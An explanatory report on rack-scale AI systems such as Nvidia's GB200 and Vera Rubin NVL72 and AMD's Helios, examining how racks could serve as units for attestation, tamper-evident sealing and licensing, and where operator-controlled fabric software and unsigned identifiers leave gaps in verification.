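# Sealed rack-scale AI systems as a unit for attestation and licensing

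## What is a rack-scale AI system, and what would it mean to govern AI by the rack?

A rack-scale AI system is a cabinet of AI chips, ordinary processors, network switches, power supplies and cooling that a company designs and sells as one machine. The AI chips, or accelerators, are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Until recently, the usual building block was a server with eight accelerators. Nvidia and AMD now sell racks that connect 72 accelerators on one fast internal network, and each accelerator can read and write the others' memory.

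Governments and researchers care about such machines because the most capable AI models need a great deal of computing power, which seems easier to control than data or algorithms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: large installations draw enough electricity to be noticeable, governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and one can count the operations a chip performs. But a rule about computing power needs a unit that officials can count, inspect and license. Most technical proposals use the single chip as that unit. The rack is a newer candidate, but no law yet licenses racks as units, and the racks on sale are not sealed.

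### Inside a GB200 NVL72

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a convenient example of a rack-scale system because its documentation is public. "GB200" refers to the board inside it, which joins two Blackwell GPUs to one Grace processor. "NVL72" refers to NVLink, Nvidia's fast interconnect, and the 72 GPUs it connects.

The cabinet holds 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, according to Nvidia's DGX GB200 user guide (2025). Each compute tray is a drawer less than five centimetres high with four GPUs and two Grace CPUs, so the cabinet has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in total. (These are counts of chip packages, which can each contain more than one piece of silicon.) Each compute tray also runs its own copy of the operating system, so in that sense the "one machine" is still 18 computers.

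The switch trays link the GPUs in those 18 computers. Each tray has two switch chips, and each chip has 72 ports, one for every GPU in the rack, so data crosses only one switch chip between any two GPUs. Each GPU can move 1.8 terabytes a second over its links, counting both directions. Across 72 GPUs, that comes to about 130 terabytes a second, the figure in Nvidia's specifications for the rack. The links run over copper cabling at the back of the cabinet, about two miles of it according to TechRadar, and a tray connects to the cabling when a technician slides it fully into place.

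The rack weighs about 1.36 tonnes and draws about 120 kilowatts. HPE, which sells its own build of the same rack, gives 132 kilowatts, with 115 cooled by liquid and 17 by air. That is consistent with Nvidia's guide, which lists eight 33-kilowatt power shelves with half their capacity in reserve, leaving 132 kilowatts. TechRadar noted that many data centres could support no more than 60 kilowatts per rack. Running one of these racks requires a building with coolant pipes and a heavy power feed, and that is a good part of why regulating by the rack is appealing.

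### The fast network and the slow one

The 72 GPUs on NVLink form a scale-up domain, a set of accelerators that share the fastest interconnect and can address one another's memory. A slower scale-out network joins many such domains into a cluster. The GB200 rack uses InfiniBand, a type of data-centre networking, as its scale-out network. Each compute tray has four InfiniBand ports of 400 gigabits a second, one per GPU.

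Inside the rack, NVLink gives each GPU 900 gigabytes a second in each direction, 18 times the 50 it gets through its InfiniBand port to machines outside. Programmers therefore try to keep the heaviest data traffic inside the rack. This difference in bandwidth is the main engineering reason to think of the rack as a single unit rather than a stack of servers.

Training a leading model takes more than one rack, however, so governing by the rack means governing parts of a larger machine. Nvidia's published comparison for training a model with 1.8 trillion parameters is based on 456 GB200 racks connected by InfiniBand.

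### Vera Rubin NVL72 and AMD Helios

Two newer racks also have 72 GPUs each, but almost everything else is different. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 has Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. AMD's Helios has MI455X GPUs and 18 CPUs in 18 compute trays, plus six switch trays. The table draws on Nvidia's current specifications for Vera Rubin and on AMD's brochure and technical introduction for Helios. The scale-out figure for the GB200 is the sum of its 72 InfiniBand ports.

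| | GB200 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | AMD Helios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| CPUs | 36 | 36 | 18 |
| Accelerator memory | 13.4 TB | 20.7 TB | up to 31 TB |
| Scale-up bandwidth, both directions | 130 TB/s | 216 TB/s | up to 260 TB/s |
| Scale-out bandwidth, both directions | 7.2 TB/s | 32.4 TB/s | up to 43 TB/s |
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic (dense), operations per second | 0.72 × 10¹⁸ | 2.52 × 10¹⁸ | up to 2.9 × 10¹⁸ |

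These numbers matter for governance in two ways. First, "one rack" is not a stable quantity of computing, since peak 4-bit arithmetic rose three and a half times between the two Nvidia racks while the chip count stayed the same. Second, the gap between bandwidth inside the rack and bandwidth leaving it is shrinking. The ratio of scale-up to scale-out bandwidth falls from 18 in the GB200 to a little under 7 in Vera Rubin and about 6 in Helios, though the comparison is rough because Nvidia does not break its newer scale-out figure down by network. If that continues, the boundary of the rack will matter less to software than it did in 2025.

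Both racks are on the market and have customers. Nvidia describes Vera Rubin NVL72 as in full production, and the Vera Rubin line brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. AMD launched Helios on 23 July (AMD, 2026). In early November its chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that the MI455X had begun shipping in volume and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first Helios racks online. Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, adds that HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro were to start shipping their versions in the fourth quarter. Two weeks later, AMD added a second GPU option for the rack, the MI450X, which has less memory but the same throughput, according to Peddie (2026), in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*.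 Within months of launch, "a Helios rack" could therefore mean more than one configuration.

### Attestation, seals and two kinds of licence

Governing AI by the rack would mean requiring each rack to provide evidence of what it contains, to be physically protected against alteration, and perhaps to stop working unless it has permission to run. Engineers have separate terms for these requirements, and the terms are easy to confuse.

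Attestation is a signed report from a device about its identity, firmware and settings. A small protected circuit in the device, its root of trust, holds a secret key and takes digital fingerprints of the firmware. The checker sends the device a fresh random number, and the device returns it with the fingerprints, all signed with its key. The checker then verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with reference values for firmware known to be good. The random number prevents an owner from replaying an old report. Attesting a rack also requires combining the reports of many devices and showing that the devices belong to one system, which is called composite attestation.

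Attestation is weak against someone who can physically modify the hardware and has enough time, so the proposals add physical protection. Opening or altering a tamper-evident object leaves a mark that an inspector or a sensor can find. A tamper-responsive object also acts when it detects an intrusion, for example by erasing its keys or disabling the hardware.

An operating licence is a signed digital permission with an expiry date. The hardware checks it, and stops or slows down if nobody renews it. An export licence, by contrast, is a government's legal permission to ship controlled goods, and has no technical effect on the hardware. A prepaid electricity meter has most of the technical features of a sealed, licensed rack. It identifies itself to the utility, carries a seal that an inspector can check, and cuts the supply when the credit runs out.

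### From the chip outwards

The modern version of the idea started with chips. *Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from running unless the chip had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. CNAS suggested tying early operating licences to the terms of export licences.

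CNAS found that leading chips already had many of the necessary features but lacked adequate physical security, because commercial security features are generally not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to close this gap, and proposed starting with licences delivered through firmware, then adding tamper-evident devices and finally nearly tamper-proof hardware.

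RAND, an American research organisation, published a paper on hardware-enabled governance in 2024 that describes one mechanism for licensing a chip's use and another for limiting which chips may work together. Drawing on that paper, Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100, an earlier accelerator, already contains counters for arithmetic operations and network traffic that designers could adapt to a licence, but cautions that those counters exist for debugging and firmware can access them.

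By 2025, where to draw the boundary had become an open question. A series of reports on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEG, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, split the design into two components. A guarantee processor would monitor an accelerator's work and check it against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure would protect the processor and accelerator from interference. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) allows the enclosure to surround a single chip, a circuit board, several accelerators in a tray, many accelerators in a rack, or something larger, up to a whole data centre.

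They see a trade-off in how large to make the enclosure. A large one is probably quicker to design and deploy, since it need not fit tightly around a particular accelerator and a standard rack gives designers fixed dimensions. But the more accelerators it contains, the more likely it is that one will fail and need servicing, and an attacker who defeats the enclosure gets everything inside. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough to verify what a developer has done, but that a binding promise about future use needs a tamper response, because the owner could otherwise break the device open and keep using it. Ansari, who reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms in 2026, concludes that tamper evidence is the right standard, on the model of international nuclear inspections.

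### Why the rack, and what that argument assumes

There are at least seven places to draw the boundary of the governed unit. The counts below use Nvidia's figure of about 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site of Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, and assume four accelerators per tray, as in the GB200.

| Unit | What it contains | Number at a 100 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | One accelerator package | 40,000 |
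| Board | Two accelerators and a CPU | 20,000 |
| Tray | Four accelerators | 10,000 |
| Rack | 72 accelerators with their switches | about 556 |
| Scale-up domain | 72 accelerators here; other systems have fewer, and planned ones span several racks | about 556 |
| Pod | A group of racks installed and networked as a block | depends on the design |
| Data centre | Everything on the site | 1 |

The argument for governing by the rack is that racks are easier to count, seal and check than individual chips. An inspector can walk past 556 racks but could not sensibly open the 10,000 drawers that hold their 40,000 chips. Each rack weighs more than a tonne and is attached to pipes, so it is hard to move, and its product name includes the chip count. If one company assembles and tests the whole rack, it can record every serial number and fit a seal before the rack leaves the factory. Because the accelerators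 exchange data over one internal network, a check placed on that network could cover all 72. AMD already says, with engineering and sales in mind, that the rack has replaced the chip and the server as the fundamental unit of AI computing.

The size and weight describe a complete rack, but a rack can be taken apart into drawers, and Nvidia also offers Rubin GPUs in a four-GPU product, the NVL4, for modular servers. A rule that covered only 72-GPU racks would miss those servers. The chip count describes the design, and a particular rack may no longer match it after two years of repairs. Whether all 72 GPUs work as one group at any given moment depends on who controls the switches.

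"One integrator" is the weakest part of the description. HPE and Supermicro both sell the GB200 rack as their own product, and Nvidia counts more than 80 partners around its rack design. AMD goes further and offers Helios as an open blueprint, so manufacturers can create their own versions and the largest cloud companies can adapt it to their buildings. "One designer" would be more accurate. That may be enough for attestation if the designer's keys are in the chips, but a seal requires someone trustworthy wherever the last panel is fitted.

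The accelerators in a rack communicate over a single internal network, but data can also enter and leave the rack by other routes. Nvidia's guide lists seven separate networks for a GB200 installation, including ones for storage, provisioning and management, and the 18 compute trays have a total of 72 InfiniBand ports in addition to their other connections. Closing off the fast internal network would leave all of these routes open, and they have to stay open for the rack to do useful work.

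Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody could open a secure enclosure once it was closed, but commercial racks are designed to be opened for maintenance. Nvidia lists improved serviceability as one purpose of its modular design, and AMD advertises that a technician can remove a compute or switch tray from a running Helios rack without draining the coolant or disturbing the other 23 trays.

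## How fixed is the number of accelerators in a rack, and who runs the fabric?

A GB200 NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs, but removing one compute tray leaves 68, and Nvidia's manuals allow for partitions of 64 or 68. Nvidia writes the software that controls the network joining the GPUs, but the rack's operator installs it, configures it and can switch it off. The argument for governing by the rack depends on a fixed number of GPUs and on the vendor managing the network, and neither condition holds very well in practice.

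### The software that controls NVLink

Before the GPUs in a rack can read one another's memory, a program has to identify the GPUs and switches present, assign them addresses and set the routes between them. Nvidia's program for this, the NMX-Controller, contains two services, according to *Cluster Management*, a chapter in Nvidia's NVLink switch manual. The subnet manager, which Nvidia adapted from its InfiniBand switches, manages the switch chips. The Global Fabric Manager sets up the GPUs' routes and creates partitions, which are groups of GPUs that may communicate only with one another. Both services run on the CPU of one switch tray, typically the first in the rack.

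To start the network, the operator first turns on the control software, which is off by default according to Nvidia's *Cluster Control*. The controller then waits for a topology setting, which specifies the expected number of GPUs and cabinets, and for a unique number to identify the domain. Once it has both, it detects the devices that are present. By default it puts every GPU it finds into one partition, so they can all exchange data. If the operator turns that default off, no GPU can reach another over NVLink until someone creates a partition by hand.

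According to Nvidia's *GB200 NVL Partition User's Guide* (2025), the control software gives each GPU a partition key, and only GPUs with the same key can communicate. A partition can contain any set of GPUs in the domain but cannot extend beyond it, and each GPU belongs to one partition at a time. Partitions are mainly used to rent parts of one rack to different customers.

The guide also notes that two GPUs attached to the same Grace processor can both reach part of that processor's memory without using NVLink, so they are not isolated from each other even if the operator puts them in different partitions. Nvidia advises keeping such pairs in the same partition or turning the memory feature off.

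### One rack, two partitions

Software on the compute trays can read two identifiers that describe this arrangement. The cluster UUID (universally unique identifier) marks the NVLink domain, Nvidia's name for a scale-up domain, and the clique ID marks the partition. Nvidia's *Running AI Workloads on Rack-Scale Supercomputers* explains that all the GPUs in an NVL72 should report the same cluster UUID, while GPUs in different partitions report different clique IDs. The identifiers are meant for schedulers, the programs that assign jobs to machines. Without them, a scheduler could spread a 16-GPU job across GPUs with no fast link between them.

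Nvidia's *NVLink Partition Management*, a page of its administration guide last updated in May 2026, gives an example for a full 72-GPU rack. The administrator logs in to the first switch tray, deletes the default partition and creates two empty ones. The administrator then adds the GPUs one at a time, putting those in trays 1 to 9 into partition 1 and those in trays 10 to 18 into partition 2.

| Stage | Partitions listed on the switch | Clique IDs that the GPUs report |
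|---|---|---|
| Before the split | One, numbered 32766, with 72 GPUs | 32766 |
| After the split, before a reset | Two, with 36 GPUs each | Four different nine-digit numbers on tray 1, still 32766 on tray 2 |
| After a reset | Two, with 36 GPUs each | 1 on trays 1 to 9, 2 on trays 10 to 18 |

The middle row shows that the identifiers can be wrong without anyone trying to deceive. The GPUs keep reporting the old partition or a meaningless number until someone resets them.

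In the final listing, 17 of the 18 trays report the same cluster UUID, as they should, but tray 3 reports a different one, and Nvidia does not explain why. It may be a leftover value or a mistake in preparing the page. Anyone who used the cluster UUID to count machines would conclude that this cabinet contains a 68-GPU domain and a separate 4-GPU domain, although the switch lists all 72 GPUs in its two partitions.

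The domain identifier shows a regulator which GPUs could work as one machine, and the partition identifier shows which of them the operator currently allows to do so. A rule based on partitions would be easy to evade. Nvidia says that setting up a partition takes a few seconds, so an owner could show an inspector two 36-GPU systems and rejoin them afterwards, although this would interrupt any running jobs. Even while split, the two halves could share a training run over InfiniBand, more slowly, because the partition restricts only NVLink. Counting the GPUs in the domain is safer, but that number can also change.

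### Where the count varies

In Nvidia's control software, the domain can hold at most 72 GPUs, and the network also runs with fewer. The partition guide shows a default partition of 64 GPUs listed as "healthy", and its sizing advice gives figures for partitions of 68 and 64. At four GPUs per tray, 64 GPUs take up 16 of the 18 trays. The other two may be missing, broken, in another partition or held back as spares. An operator has a good reason to keep spares, since a job planned for 64 GPUs can restart using a spare tray after a failure instead of waiting for a repair.

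Eight GPUs per rack adds up to 4,448 GPUs at the 100-megawatt site described earlier, which has about 556 racks. That is almost as many as 62 full racks hold. An official who estimated the computing power in use by multiplying the number of racks by 72 could be wrong by that much, even if every operator kept honest records.

The software's totals can also overstate the number of GPUs present. A failed GPU stays on its partition's list until the operator removes it. If a technician takes out a whole tray, the list keeps the tray's four GPUs and marks them as having no NVLink, while the partition's status remains "healthy". The total can therefore be 72 with only 68 GPUs in the cabinet, and a checker would have to read each GPU's status to notice.

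Whether the GPUs in a replacement tray join a partition automatically depends on how the operator defined the partition. A location-based partition is a list of slots, and any GPU installed in those slots joins automatically. A partition can instead be a list of GPUs by their unique identifiers, 64-bit numbers assigned during manufacture, in which case new GPUs usually stay outside until someone adds them. The default partition is an exception, because it uses identifiers but also absorbs any GPU it finds until an administrator first changes the partitions. A regulator would presumably prefer the list of identifiers, because a swap then requires a deliberate change to the record, but at present the operator chooses.

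A 72-GPU domain can also span two cabinets. Nvidia designed a version of the GB200, the NVL36x2, with 36 GPUs and nine switch trays in each cabinet. Cables called trunk links connect the switch trays in one cabinet to those in the other. Nvidia's January 2026 release notes (Nvidia, 2026) list both this layout and the single-cabinet one among the software's features. The controller also has settings for a single 36-GPU cabinet.

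A rule that counted cabinets would therefore count an NVL36x2 as two units and an NVL72 as one, though both connect 72 GPUs. It might also miss the conversion of two separate 36-GPU cabinets into one 72-GPU domain. If the cabinets' switch trays had outward-facing ports, which only some models have, someone could do this by connecting the trunk cables and changing the topology setting.

The number of connected GPUs can change from day to day because of the trunk cables. If a cable fails and there is no spare, a setting the operator chose in advance determines what the software does. It may drop some GPUs from the network to keep the rest at full speed, keep them all at a lower speed, or stop the partition until someone intervenes. This describes a system with two cabinets, and planned systems such as the NVL576 have more cabinets.

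### Who signs the software and who controls it

Nvidia writes the software and signs the firmware for the NVLink network, but the operator does nearly everything else. Nvidia's release notes list signed packages for the compute trays and switch trays, along with files of reference values for attestation.

The signature limits what the operator can change. Petrie and Aarne explain that a device with secure boot runs only firmware signed by its manufacturer, and that a device with rollback protection also rejects versions that are too old. Ordinary software has no such protection, so whoever administers the machine can modify or replace it. The operator still has some choice of signed firmware version, since Nvidia's notes list supported downgrades as well as upgrades.

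The NMX-Controller ships inside Nvidia's switch operating system, but administrators run it much like ordinary software. In Nvidia's worked example, the administrator has root access to the switch, the highest level of control. Nvidia's *Cluster Applications Commands* gives one-line commands for starting and stopping the controller, and *SDN Commands* shows how to load a configuration file for it from a remote server. Nvidia tells administrators who want to change many GPUs at once to download a third-party tool from GitHub and install it on the switch. The workaround for one fault in earlier versions was to stop the controller, delete some of its stored files and restart it.

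Companies that spend heavily on a machine reasonably expect to administer it, and a fabric that only Nvidia could reconfigure would be a nuisance whenever a tray failed. But a governance scheme that relies on the controller's data about the rack depends on a program that the regulated party runs.

### Could an operator misreport the topology?

An owner could probably make a rack appear to have more or fewer accelerators than it does, with little more than the access described in the manuals. The owner might want the rack to look smaller to stay below some threshold, or to look complete after some of its trays had gone to a buyer who could not legally have them.

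Some of the identifiers are labels that the operator can set. An administrator can change the chassis ID, which numbers the cabinet, with a single command. At start-up, the controller waits for settings that include the domain's UUID. Nvidia's *gRPC API*, the reference for programs that communicate with the controller, describes that state as pending configuration from the user, which suggests that the UUID is assigned during set-up rather than built into the hardware.

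The controller reads the chassis serial number from a small memory chip. That makes the number look more reliable, but the chip sits on one of the cable cartridges at the back of the cabinet, and Nvidia's guide provides for replacing those cartridges. If the new cartridge has a different number, a legitimate repair could change the cabinet's identity. Someone could presumably also move the old cartridge, and the serial number with it, to another cabinet.

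Of the identifiers the controller reports, the GPU's unique identifier is the best because the operator does not choose it. But the controller reports it as a plain number, and none of the replies in the API documentation has a field for a signature from the GPU or the controller. The controller reports the cluster UUID, the clique ID and the chassis serial number in the same unsigned form.

Operators can encrypt the connection to the controller, although the software also permits an unencrypted one. Encryption protects a reply in transit but doesn't ensure that the reply is true, and the operator manages the certificates at the switch end. Unless some other protection prevents it, an operator with root access could run a substitute program that answers in the controller's format and lists any 72 GPUs the operator chooses. An inspector relying only on those answers couldn't detect the substitution.

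The controller checks the wiring by comparing the links it detects with those implied by the topology setting, and it rejects requests to change partitions when trunk cables are in the wrong ports. These checks are good at catching honest mistakes but much weaker against a dishonest operator, who selects the topology setting and controls the machine that reports the result.

Software faults can also produce false reports. Nvidia's release notes include fixes for a bug that could list a GPU as healthy while it was resetting and for another that left stale health records after a compute tray was removed. Such bugs matter little to an engineer, who can check again a minute later, but they would matter much more if a company could lose its licence over a mismatch in the records.

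A physical test would be harder to fake than a list of identifiers. Nvidia's software package includes a tool for measuring bandwidth between GPUs on different trays, and a slower network could not match the speed of 72 GPUs exchanging data over NVLink. But the inspector would need to trust the computers that ran the test, which also belong to the operator. Signed evidence from the switch trays that their firmware is genuine would help, but it would not show which trays are connected to each other.

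### AMD Helios: the same functions, more suppliers

AMD built the internal network of Helios from more widely available parts than Nvidia uses. The accelerators connect through UALink, an open standard, but AMD carries the UALink traffic over Ethernet because UALink switch chips were not ready in time, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive*. Each of the six switch trays holds two Broadcom Tomahawk 6 Ethernet chips, and every GPU has three links to each of the 12 chips. The cabinet follows Open Rack Wide, a mechanical standard from Meta, according to Tom's Hardware's *HPE adopts AMD Helios rack architecture for 2026 AI systems*.

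AMD's control software does much the same work as Nvidia's. *Resilient Scale-Up Networking Built for Production AI* (AMD, 2026) describes a fabric manager, an operating system for the switches called AMD Fabric OS, and "vPods", which is AMD's name for partitions. ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios MI400 System Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) adds that the fabric manager runs as three cooperating copies on the switches. If one copy fails, the other two keep working, and if two fail, the remaining one can only read the configuration. This design protects against breakdowns but offers less protection against an owner, who has physical possession of all three copies.

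Helios can also lose a whole switch tray and keep its 72 GPUs connected through the other five, at lower bandwidth. According to Nvidia's 2025 guide, the failure of one switch tray in an NVL72 cuts every GPU off from NVLink. A check for a complete set of parts would therefore affect the two racks differently. A licence that required all six switch trays to respond would shut down a Helios rack after a failure that AMD designed it to survive.

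| | GB200 NVL72 | AMD Helios |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Nvidia | AMD |
| Scale-up switch chips | Nvidia | Broadcom |
| Switch tray | Nvidia's design | AMD's design, or HPE's own |
| Switch operating system | Nvidia's NVOS | AMD Fabric OS; SONiC on HPE's tray |
| Fabric manager | NMX-Controller | AMD Fabric Manager |
| Name for a partition | NVLink partition | vPod |

HPE is the clearest example of a manufacturer changing the design. CRN's *HPE Backs AMD's 'Helios' AI Server Rack With Bespoke Juniper Scale-Up Switch* reports that HPE's networking subsidiary, Juniper, was developing a switch with Broadcom specifically for HPE's version of the rack. *204.8T of Switching Capacity per Tray in the AMD Helios AI Rack* (2026), a personal blog post about HPE's display model, lists the tray's operating system as the open-source SONiC. The post is weak evidence for how the finished product will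 divide the work between HPE's software and AMD's, but if it is right, anyone checking the rack would need reference values from HPE as well as AMD.

If a regulator wanted one company to certify that an HPE Helios rack contained 72 GPUs on a single network, HPE would be the natural candidate because it could vouch for the switch tray and the assembly of the rack. It would still have to check and rely on evidence from AMD about the GPUs and from Broadcom about the switch chips. A different manufacturer would have the same responsibility for its own version of the rack. If a cloud company adapted AMD's blueprint to its own buildings, the company certifying the rack might also be the company using it.

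The mixture has some advantages. Petrie and Aarne want governance hardware that outsiders can audit for hidden surveillance or control, and an open-source switch operating system gives auditors more to examine than a proprietary one. If each company signed for its own parts and somebody compared the results, a false report might also require more than one company to cooperate. Nvidia's rack has one obvious company to hold responsible for the design, but that company's mistakes or hidden features could affect every rack.

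Nvidia's racks do not all have the same parts, however. Amazon uses its own network cards instead of Nvidia's in NVL72 systems. Those cards serve the scale-out network, so the change does not affect the 72-GPU NVLink domain. But the rack no longer matches Nvidia's standard parts list, and Amazon would have to supply the reference values for the cards that carry data out of the rack.

One of Petrie and Aarne's proposals is a similar substitution, replacing the network card with a version that contains the guarantee processor from their flexHEG design. They think companies other than the accelerator's designer might be able to build this card, which could put governance hardware into racks sooner than waiting for new chips would. A rule that fixed a rack's parts list at the factory would prohibit this change as well as Amazon's.

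## What can the parts of a rack prove about themselves today?

Many of the chips in a GB200 rack hold a secret key and can sign a statement about their own identity and firmware. Such a statement is better evidence than the lists from Nvidia's control software, which are unsigned. But each chip's statement covers only itself or the one component it guards, so a checker gets many separate reports about parts.

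### One attestation from start to finish

The GB200's switch tray is the best-documented case. According to Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View*, five parts of the tray each have an external root of trust, on a separate small chip. The five parts are the management controller (a small computer for administering the tray remotely), an FPGA (a chip with reprogrammable circuits), the CPU and the two NVLink switch chips.

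Suppose a verifier, meaning whoever does the checking, wants to examine one of the switch chips:

1. The verifier logs in to the management controller and asks which parts can attest. The controller returns the names of the five roots of trust.
2. The verifier downloads the certificate chain for the switch chip's root of trust. The chain connects the key in that root of trust to Nvidia's certificate authority.
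3. The verifier generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it with a request for all the measurements.
4. The controller forwards the request over SPDM, a standard protocol for this kind of exchange between components. The root of trust signs its measurements together with the nonce.
5. The verifier fetches the result, checks the signature, follows the certificates up to Nvidia's and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
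6. The verifier compares the measurements with a reference manifest, a signed file in which Nvidia lists the correct values for that firmware release.

Most of the measurements are SHA-384 hashes, 48-byte fingerprints that change completely if anyone alters a single bit of the firmware.

The management controller only relays messages between the verifier and the root of trust. It can block or delay a request, but it can't forge a reply, because the signing key stays inside the root of trust. The verifier still needs the operator's cooperation, because the controller requires a login.

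The verifier also has to choose the nonce. The nonce is optional in the tray's command-line tool, and if the request omits it, the management controller generates one. A regulator who accepted a file produced that way couldn't tell whether the tray had signed it that morning or a year earlier.

### What the signature covers

Each root of trust returns 64 measurements, which Nvidia's *eRoT Measurements* lists. Of these, 28 have a reference value, 24 are reserved or unused, and 12 carry information but have no reference value.

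The 28 values include hashes of the running firmware and of both stored copies, along with the state of the fuses that block outdated versions. They also record whether the root of trust has a debug token installed, whether one was ever installed, and how many times. Debug access can weaken a device's protections, so a regulator would want to know about past use even if the device looks normal now.

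The 12 include the root of trust's serial number and a number for the tray. Nvidia tells verifiers to ignore any measurement without a reference value, which makes sense for a customer who only wants to verify the firmware. But a regulator counting machines would especially need the serial number. It could record the serial numbers at the factory and compare them later. Because the root of trust signs its serial number, faking one would be much harder than changing the chassis number in the control software. However, the serial number belongs to the security chip, so replacing the chip during a repair would change it.

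Genuine trays can fail the comparison. Each root of trust keeps two copies of the firmware and, after an update, takes a few minutes to copy the new version over the old one. The manifest is written for matching copies, so a check during those minutes can find a discrepancy. Nvidia's *SPDM Reference Measurements* describes a similar case, in which both switch chips in a tray share one set of reference values but an update can reach one chip before the other.

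### The boot chain and where it stops

The switch tray has a sixth signer, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) connected to its CPU. A TPM is a standard security chip that keeps a running record of what a computer loads as it starts. Each time the firmware measures a new piece of code, the TPM updates one of its registers:

new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

Software can't write a chosen value into a TPM register, so the register reaches the expected value only if the computer loads the expected code in the expected order. When a verifier requests a quote, the TPM signs the register values together with the verifier's nonce. The management controller can't supply quotes, so a verifier has to request them through the switch's operating system, which can also return the other five reports.

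The quote covers eight registers, but Nvidia's *TPM Measurements* (2025) gives reference values for only two. One records the CPU's core firmware, and the other records the secure-boot policy, which determines whose signed software the tray will start. The register for the operating system's boot loaders has no reference value, but a regulator could obtain one by recording the register's value on a tray it trusted.

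A bigger gap is that none of the eight registers covers ordinary programs that start later, such as the NMX-Controller. An administrator could probably run the substitute controller described earlier without changing any measurement that Nvidia publishes a value for, and every signature in the tray would still be valid.

### How many signers a rack has

The nine switch trays have 54 signers, six in each. Nvidia's documents are less direct about the compute trays. Its *Compute Tray Firmware Update Process* lists the updatable firmware on a GB200 compute tray, with entries for six external roots of trust, four GPUs, four ConnectX-7 network cards and two other network cards. The roots of trust protect two management controllers, two CPUs and two FPGAs. A part's presence on the list means that an administrator can update its firmware, but doesn't prove that the part will answer a challenge.

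There is other evidence for some of the parts. Nvidia attests Blackwell GPUs through a service described below, and Nvidia's introduction to device attestation lists the ConnectX-7 among the products that support it.

| Signer | Per tray | Trays | Per rack | Evidence that it attests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roots of trust in switch trays | 5 | 9 | 45 | Nvidia documents them for this tray |
| TPMs in switch trays | 1 | 9 | 9 | Nvidia documents them for this tray |
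| GPUs | 4 | 18 | 72 | Nvidia's service attests this generation |
| ConnectX-7 cards | 4 | 18 | 72 | Nvidia lists the model as attesting |
| Roots of trust in compute trays | 6 | 18 | 108 | Inferred from the firmware inventory |
| Other network cards | 2 | 18 | 36 | Inferred from the firmware inventory |

The documents cover only the first four rows, which add up to 198. All six rows add up to 342. The larger total is plausible because, according to its release notes, Nvidia supplies reference manifests for the corresponding compute-tray firmware in the GB300, the GB200's close successor (Nvidia, 2026). The GB300 compute tray also has a TPM, according to Nvidia's *Appendix B*. If GB200 compute trays have one too, that would add 18.

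Some parts of the rack have no documented way to sign anything. The GB300 release notes list firmware versions for the power shelves, which come from two outside suppliers, but no reference manifest. The gap is more serious for the copper cabling at the back of the cabinet, because it determines which trays connect to each other.

### How Nvidia checks a GPU

Nvidia also offers to act as the verifier for GPUs. A customer's software sends signed evidence from a GPU to Nvidia's cloud-based Remote Attestation Service, which checks the GPU's certificates and whether Nvidia has revoked any of them. The service then compares the measurements with two Reference Integrity Manifests, one for the GPU's built-in firmware and one for the driver release. Nvidia generates these manifests whenever it builds a new version and keeps them in a central repository.

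The service returns its verdict as a signed token, so the operator can pass it to someone else without being able to change it. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the token's contents, which include the GPU's model and unique identifier, its firmware and driver versions, and whether secure boot and the debugging functions are on. The token also records whether the nonce and measurements matched.

The "driver" manifest covers the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, according to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The GPU signs measurements of this firmware, but the attestation doesn't directly check the driver itself, which runs on the host computer under the operator's control. Checking the driver requires a separate attestation of the host.

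When a customer submits evidence from several GPUs, the service returns an overall result and a separate token for each device, according to Nvidia's release notes. The customer's software assembles the evidence, so an overall pass for four GPUs shows only that those four passed. The result would be the same if the machine contained a fifth GPU that the software left out.

Some working, untampered Hopper GPUs, the generation before Blackwell, have also failed attestation. These GPUs have a repair feature that permanently switches off a faulty memory channel. The repair changes the GPU's measurements, and older drivers didn't recognise the change as legitimate. Nvidia issued an advisory explaining that such a failure was not a security problem.

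False alarms of this kind would add up across a large site. With 198 reports from each of 556 racks, a verifier would have about 110,000 reports to check in each round. A computer can do that easily, but if one report in a thousand failed for an innocent reason, someone would have to explain about 110 failures every round. A licence that lapsed automatically after a failed check would therefore need a grace period or a way to appeal.

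### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia made GPU attestation a routine check in May 2026 with Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. The operator installs a small open-source program, or agent, on each computer that hosts GPUs. The agent collects signed evidence and sends it to the Remote Attestation Service, and the operator sees a pass or fail for each GPU on a dashboard. The checks run daily or on demand, according to Nvidia's launch announcement.

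The service monitors the health of Hopper GPUs but attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Nvidia's set-up guide, *DEB Installation*, says this attestation does not work on systems in confidential-computing mode, the setting that hides a customer's data from the machine's operator. A cloud company that turned this mode on would have to attest those GPUs in some other way.

Fleet Intelligence began as an opt-in service. Before the launch, Nvidia said the software could read data from GPUs but not change their settings, and that its GPUs have no kill switches or hardware for tracking. An administrator can disconnect the agent from the service with one command and uninstall it with another. The GPUs keep running either way, so Nvidia would see only that the reports had stopped.

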